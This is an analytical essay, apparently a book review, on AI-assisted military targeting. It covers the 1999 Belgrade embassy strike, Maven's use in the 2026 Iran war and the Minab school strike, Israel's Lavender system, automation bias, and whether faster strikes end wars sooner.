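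General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, had demanded two thousand targets. With a quota that large, staff could easily justify targeting almost anything connected to the Serbian government. The CIA proposed only one target during the war, the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency. Its analysts had a street address but no coordinates, so they estimated the location from three outdated maps and got it wrong by 440 metres. The building they picked was the Chinese embassy, which had recently moved there. The State Department knew about the move, but nobody had entered it in the military's database of facilities.

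Several later reviews missed the error because each relied on the one before, a problem Lindsay calls circular reporting. On the slide, the target looked as well checked as hundreds of others that NATO had struck without incident. An intelligence analyst with doubts telephoned headquarters on the night of the attack. When asked specifically about harm to civilians, he could not name a concern, and the strike went ahead. Lindsay wrote in his journal that it was "an immense error, perfectly packaged". The Chinese government did not accept that the strike was an accident.

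Circular reporting is dangerous because checks that rely on the same source can look independent. Suppose, for illustration, that each reviewer has a one in ten chance of missing a wrong location. If three reviewers check independently, all three will miss it only once in a thousand cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the second and third merely consult the same database as the first, the chance that all three miss it stays at one in ten, even though the folder still has three signatures.

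This example partly supports the case for compression. Reviews that only copy one another add time and almost no safety, so a headquarters could drop two of the three with little added risk. Software that connected the State Department's records to the military's database might also have flagged the new embassy. But if a dozen feeds all draw on one old entry, a system that combines them will make the entry look better supported than it is. An outdated database entry also preceded the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026.

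Staffing may have mattered too. Major Chance Smith, a U.S. Air Force intelligence officer, writes that the service abolished its career field for targeting officers after the 1991 Gulf War and cut their training. When NATO wanted two thousand targets in 1999, it may have had too few people experienced enough to see that a street address was not enough.

### British and American shifts in 2003

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* reported in March 2003, the month the US-led invasion of Iraq began, that the Air Force wanted to strike urgent targets in under ten minutes. It was looking for ways to save time in all six steps of the kill chain and in the "seams" between them.

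Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe, who had worked in the air operations centre that ran these strikes, wrote a study of the operation. Royal Air Force officers led some of the shifts. Artificial Bureaucracy quotes Fyfe's observation that Americans in charge pressed ahead, while British officers reconsidered the risks and benefits before approving a strike. Fyfe thought this had "a very positive dampening effect" on a pace that was sometimes chaotic. He reported no friendly-fire incidents or significant collateral damage on the British-led shifts, and he recalled numerous occasions when the officer in charge had stopped the operation from moving too fast.

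*Artificial Bureaucracy* concludes that the British shifts were slower and that the extra time let officers catch mistakes. Fyfe's observations fit that explanation but do not establish it. The British officers also had stricter rules of engagement, so they may have avoided harm by rejecting risky targets rather than by taking longer. Neither officers nor targets were randomly assigned to shifts. Stutz (2003), in *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting*, described the urgent-targeting team estimating the danger to civilians before each strike, so all the shifts may have shared some safeguards.

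Luck is another possible explanation, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose British officers led a third of the shifts and the centre had three serious incidents in the whole war. If nationality made no difference, the chance of all three falling on American shifts would be (2/3)³, or about 30 percent. The comparison also leaves out any harm caused by caution, which would depend on how many targets escaped during the extra minutes and what they did afterwards.

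Artificial Bureaucracy adds a second example from the same war. Marc Garlasco, then the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting, recommended fifty strikes on Iraqi leaders. The bombs hit where he intended, but none of the strikes killed its target. The essay attributes this to the speed of the targeting cycle, though its own account points to bad intelligence. More time would have helped only if the staff had a way to find out where the leaders were.

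### What the reviewers doubted

The reviewers praised Lindsay's book almost without reservation, and their objections mainly concerned how much it proves. Biddle could not tell whether the cases were meant to test the theory or only illustrate it, since too many other things varied between them. He also wanted to know how much information practice matters for victory. An army might do better to spend its money on soldiers, firepower or training, and the book gives no way to compare these options.

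In his reply, Lindsay largely agrees. He says that he gave up some precision to keep the theory readable, and that close observation of a few units is better for building theories than for testing them. He adds that information practice affects everything else, because logistics, training and firepower all depend on information, so he expects defeats and information friction to occur together. This makes the theory harder to test, because if poor training causes both confusion and defeat, finding confusion on the losing side does not show that it caused the defeat. Lindsay also accepts that a force with serious information problems can win if its enemy is even unluckier. He is more confident that information practice will matter more as armed forces rely more on information technology.

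Myriam Dunn Cavelty, a Swiss scholar of cybersecurity, objects that each case mainly covers one kind of practice, so the book cannot show that organisations pass through all four stages of the cycle. In reply, Lindsay restates the cycle but offers no case that completes it. The first transition, in which an enemy adapts to a system that works well, has more support. The North Vietnamese fooled Igloo White's sensors, and Landau praises Lindsay's account of how al-Qaeda adjusted to American drones.

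Cronin objects that Lindsay attacks a view few people still hold. In the 1990s, advocates of a "Revolution in Military Affairs" predicted that American sensors and networks would give commanders near-complete knowledge of the battlefield. After Iraq and Afghanistan, she asks, "Does anyone still believe that fantastical notion?" Lindsay answers that he used "Revolution in Military Affairs" as shorthand for a habit of thought that existed decades earlier and has returned since. Cronin is probably right about the extreme version, but the belief that faster decisions bring victory was central to the Third Offset Strategy of 2014. H. R. McMaster, a former U.S. national security adviser, also warns in an endorsement of Lindsay's book that some in the defence community are enamoured of AI and neglect the countermeasures enemies will develop.

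Dunn Cavelty also challenges the theory's basic division between an organisation and the world outside it. Lindsay treats a mismatch between the two as something the organisation must correct by describing the world better. But Dunn Cavelty argues that information practice can change that world, or even help create it. People decide what to look for before they collect data, and that decision shapes the data. Lindsay says he completely agrees, and that he separated the organisation from the world only to make the analysis manageable.

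If a task force in a place like Anbar raids the wrong man's house, his brothers may join the insurgency. Their names then appear in the next set of reports, which makes the original chart seem right about the family. Reveron recalls Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's question from early in the Iraq war, "Are we creating more terrorists than we're killing?" A unit in that position could raid more targets per day, and spend less time on each, partly because its own mistakes kept creating new targets.

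## What have the wars in Gaza and Iran shown about speed and judgment?

Lindsay's book covers wars fought before armed forces used modern AI to help choose targets. Israel has since used AI this way in Gaza, and the United States has in Iran, both on a large scale. The American campaign in particular produced startling numbers, but they measure different things, and none shows how well anyone checked the targets.

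### What the speed figures count

The best-known figure for staff per target comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. CSIS quotes an assessment that about 20 people using Maven matched the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *The Unintended Consequences of Iran’s Asymmetric Strategy and America’s AI War* dates the 20-person team to 2020 instead (Feldstein 2026).

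If the comparison holds, the same work now needs a hundredth as many people. But an exercise has no real enemy trying to hide, and the 20 people do not include the engineers who maintain the data feeds or the analysts who compiled the target database. It is unclear how many such people the original 2,000 included.

In 2024 the Pentagon set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people shared the work equally, each would make 50 decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds. Some of those decisions may be to reject a target, so 1,000 decisions would not necessarily mean 1,000 strikes.

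The figures from Iran do measure strikes. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS says this was ten times what was possible before Maven. By the first ceasefire, about 38 days later, they had hit more than 13,000, an average of roughly 340 a day, or about a third of the opening rate. In a passage Feldstein quotes from her book *Project Maven*, Katrina Manson puts the system's capacity with language models at 5,000 targets a day, far above that average.

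The opening day was probably exceptional because planners had spent weeks preparing for it. Feldstein reports that they had largely exhausted Iran's high-value targets by the ceasefire. The military had also fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles and about half its stock of extended-range stealth cruise missiles, and faster software would not have replaced them.

In Iran, as in the public demonstrations, Maven sped up finding, fixing and the clerical part of the target step. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, summarising a talk by Cameron Stanley, reports that Maven also proposed a direction of attack and a munition. According to Feldstein, it drafted legal justifications too. A lawyer still has to check whether such a draft is true, and none of the speed figures include the time spent on that check, on estimating civilian harm or on assessing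 the strike afterwards.

They don't cover accuracy either. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has probably improved since those figures were published.

### The school in Minab

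On the first morning of the Iran war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Just Security, a legal publication, identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk, which no other country in the war is known to operate.

The school had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, but by 2016 a fence separated the school from the base. The New York Times (2026) found that the school had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. But Central Command, the headquarters running the war, received an entry from the Defense Intelligence Agency that still labelled the building a military target.

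In July, 25 senators wrote to the Pentagon in a letter posted by Senator Schiff's office (2026). They cited press reports that an analyst had noted in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school. The analyst recorded this in a tool that was not connected to the targeting database. Others reviewed the site several times in later years, but nobody updated its entry in the database. As with the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, another part of the government had the correct information.

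The targeting software also warned its users that the intelligence was old. *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, by CNN's Cohen, reports that senior commanders bypassed warnings that information about potential targets was severely out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets.

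Maven's role in the strike is uncertain. US forces used it throughout the campaign, but its image-recognition models may never have assessed this building, and the system may only have passed on the Defense Intelligence Agency's label. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools helped pick targets but humans approved the strike, according to a summary by the news aggregator Particle News.

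Reports of the death toll differ. Iranian state media gave a toll of 168 children and 14 adults. The senators cited at least 175 deaths, including about 120 children, and ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) reported more than 165.

A general from outside Central Command investigated and submitted his findings in April. By mid-July the Pentagon had not released them, and President Trump said he doubted a conclusive report was possible. Cohen also found that the military had not ordered the last stage of its usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the available intelligence. A US official told him that the investigation was meant to replace that stage and needed more time because the failures went back years. Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators' interviews had revealed, although commanders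 still launching strikes could have used it to avoid similar mistakes.

Spending more time on the same folder probably would not have caught the error because, as Semafor notes, reviewers had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite images with old ones. But normal vetting should involve more than rereading the folder. A description quoted by The Intercept (2026) includes corroborating the target with other intelligence and checking for civilians in as near to real time as possible. Either check could have revealed a school with a painted playground.

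Analysts can re-verify old targets before a strike. If each target took one analyst two hours, 20 analysts working ten hours a day could re-verify a thousand targets in ten days. The real workload may have been much larger, but the military had weeks to prepare, and re-verifying targets during those weeks would not have lengthened the kill chain once the war began.

Reducing civilian harm requires staff. ProPublica reports that the Trump administration eliminated about 90 percent of the Pentagon's programme for this work. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and the military refilled only a handful of the posts for the Iran campaign.

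More automation might have helped as well. Comparing two satellite images is a prediction task, and software could do it for every target on the list. This fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's claim that AI makes good data more valuable. But the comparison would have helped only if someone had acted on the result. The commanders already had a warning and judged that speed was worth the risk of ignoring it.

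### Lavender and Gospel

Israel's use of AI in Gaza had raised similar questions two years earlier. Its Lavender software listed people as suspected militants, while Gospel recommended buildings to strike. Much of what is publicly known about Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation in *+972 Magazine* by the journalist Yuval Abraham, who relied on anonymous Israeli intelligence officers.

The main claims, as Feldstein summarises them, are that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks of the war, that it was wrong in about 10 percent of cases, and that officers sometimes had only 20 seconds to approve a target. Abraham's sources said they mainly used this time to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said its information systems were merely tools for analysts.

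Twenty seconds seems short enough to encourage automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants. In the article that Georgia Tech republished in March 2026, Lindsay argues that Israel's lax rules of engagement probably mattered more than this bias. Abraham's sources said the rules let officers accept the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

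A hypothetical example shows why Lindsay may be right. Suppose an army strikes 1,000 people from a list that is 10 percent wrong, and each strike also kills five bystanders. Removing every wrong name would prevent 100 strikes and 600 deaths. Keeping the errors but limiting bystander deaths to one per strike would prevent 4,000 deaths.

But the list matters too, because its length determines how often the army can apply the rules. The same rules would kill far fewer people with 500 names than with 37,000. The two explanations also overlap, because someone in the Israeli military decided, or at least accepted, that 20 seconds was enough, a human judgment made once for thousands of targets.

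The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested automation bias in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999) by having students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. Some students had an automated aid that was usually right. Those students noticed only 59 percent of the events the aid failed to flag, while students without it noticed 97 percent of them. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges showed it was wrong.

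Trained intelligence officers might be more sceptical than students. But the students could check the aid against gauges that were always correct, and an officer with 20 seconds to review a name from Lavender has nothing comparable.

Minab does not fit this pattern well. The reviewers may have trusted an old database entry too much, but the commanders reportedly erred by overriding the computer's warning, and training people to be more sceptical of software would not prevent that.

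### Approving without deciding

These cases point to a weakness in Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument. Judgment can become more valuable while each target gets less of it. Twenty people have 1,200 minutes of attention to give in an hour. At the rate of the first day in Iran, about 42 targets an hour, they could spend nearly 29 minutes on each. At 1,000 decisions an hour they would have 72 seconds for each, which is hardly enough time for the person approving a strike to make a good judgment.

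Feldstein thinks this happens in practice. Maven removed some pointless steps, such as copying targets between spreadsheets, but it also removed deliberate checks. He argues that if officers have about 70 seconds for each target, the system favours approval even when confidence is low. That seems right, but the 70-second figure comes from the 2024 goal, and the pace in Iran does not show that officers there had so little time. The reported 20 seconds in Gaza is better evidence for his concern.

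Others share this concern. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval might not be enough to ensure control. Summers (2026) argues in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that Western militaries cannot keep their current standard of oversight at machine speed. He wants allied governments to agree now on which judgments should remain human.

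Summers describes how British targeting usefully divides the work between a legal adviser, who says whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser, who says whether it is a good idea. A lawful strike on an enemy commander may still split a coalition or turn a friendly community hostile. Deciding whether a strike is a good idea takes the kind of judgment Goldfarb and Lindsay have in mind. This step is easy to skip when time is short, because no fixed rule determines the answer.

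In a March 2026 article, Lindsay points out that people design these systems, check and interpret their output, and repair them when they break. The American campaign in Iran relied on decades of trial and error in gathering intelligence and coordinating operations. He writes that "Commanders still command" and argues that all this makes humans more important.

Feldstein offers some of the best evidence for this, though he worries more about oversight. In the podcast *AI Targeting Systems Are Coming—But Not as Fast as You Think* (Klonick, Feldstein and Patja, 2026), he argues that only a few highly capable militaries will be able to run a system like Maven in the near future. They need sensors, intercepted communications, computing power and trained staff, as well as weapons. Even Israel ran out of server space for the phone calls it intercepted and turned to Microsoft's data centres in Europe.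 Models that recognised 70 percent of objects in places like Afghanistan recognised less than 30 percent in terrain like the Philippines, so engineers need new labelled images for each theatre. Feldstein expects simpler AI on drones and other battlefield devices to spread faster.

But most of the people in Lindsay's account work before or after the decision to strike. An engineer who labels images of jungle is essential to the system but has no say in whether to bomb a particular house. The Pentagon's assurance that humans approve every strike establishes who is responsible, but not how much that person considered. Goldfarb and Lindsay and their critics can therefore both be right, because the first two are describing the whole organisation and the critics are describing the officer at the screen.

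### Has faster striking ended wars sooner?

Israel had a long list of targets within weeks, yet the war in Gaza went on for two years before the ceasefire of October 2025. The political scientist James Fearon's bargaining model of war, set out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), helps explain why more strikes need not bring a quick settlement. Fearon starts from the fact that war harms both sides, so there should usually be some deal that both prefer to fighting.

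Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100. Country A has a 70 percent chance of winning a war, which would cost each side 10. A therefore expects 60 from fighting and B expects 20. Any deal that gives A between 60 and 80 is better for both. But if B thinks A has only a 40 percent chance of winning, B expects 50 from fighting and will not offer A more than 50, so they fight.

Fast and accurate strikes can help here by convincing B that it is weaker than it thought. They do much less about another obstacle Fearon identifies, that neither side may be able to trust the other to keep a deal. If B gives up its missiles, A may come back next year and demand 90. B may then prefer to keep fighting, however many targets A can hit in a day. B can also look for ways to make the war more expensive for A.

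Iran did the latter. According to Feldstein, it lost most of its senior leaders and suffered damage equal to 57 percent of its annual economic output. Yet it fired more than 1,300 missiles, launched over 4,400 drone attacks and closed the Strait of Hormuz. By May, intelligence reports suggested Iran had restored 30 of its 33 missile sites along the strait.

The first ceasefire did not settle the war. The United States and Iran reached another in June, but Trump declared it over in July (Holland and Alashray, 2026, *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over*). By August, two major diplomatic efforts had produced pauses but no lasting agreement (Al-Monitor, 2026, *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff*). In November the two governments were negotiating quietly, and Trump said new American attacks were "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress (Salem, 2026, *US and Iran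 are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*).

A defender of compression could reply that without Maven the United States might have needed months to do the same damage and might have lost more people. That is plausible, though one war is too little evidence to settle it. But more than nine months after the first strikes, the United States was relying on a much slower kind of pressure, a naval blockade. CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz* reported on 3 December 2026 that the blockade had turned back or rerouted 163 commercial ships. Iran claimed that another oil tanker had struck a mine in the strait.
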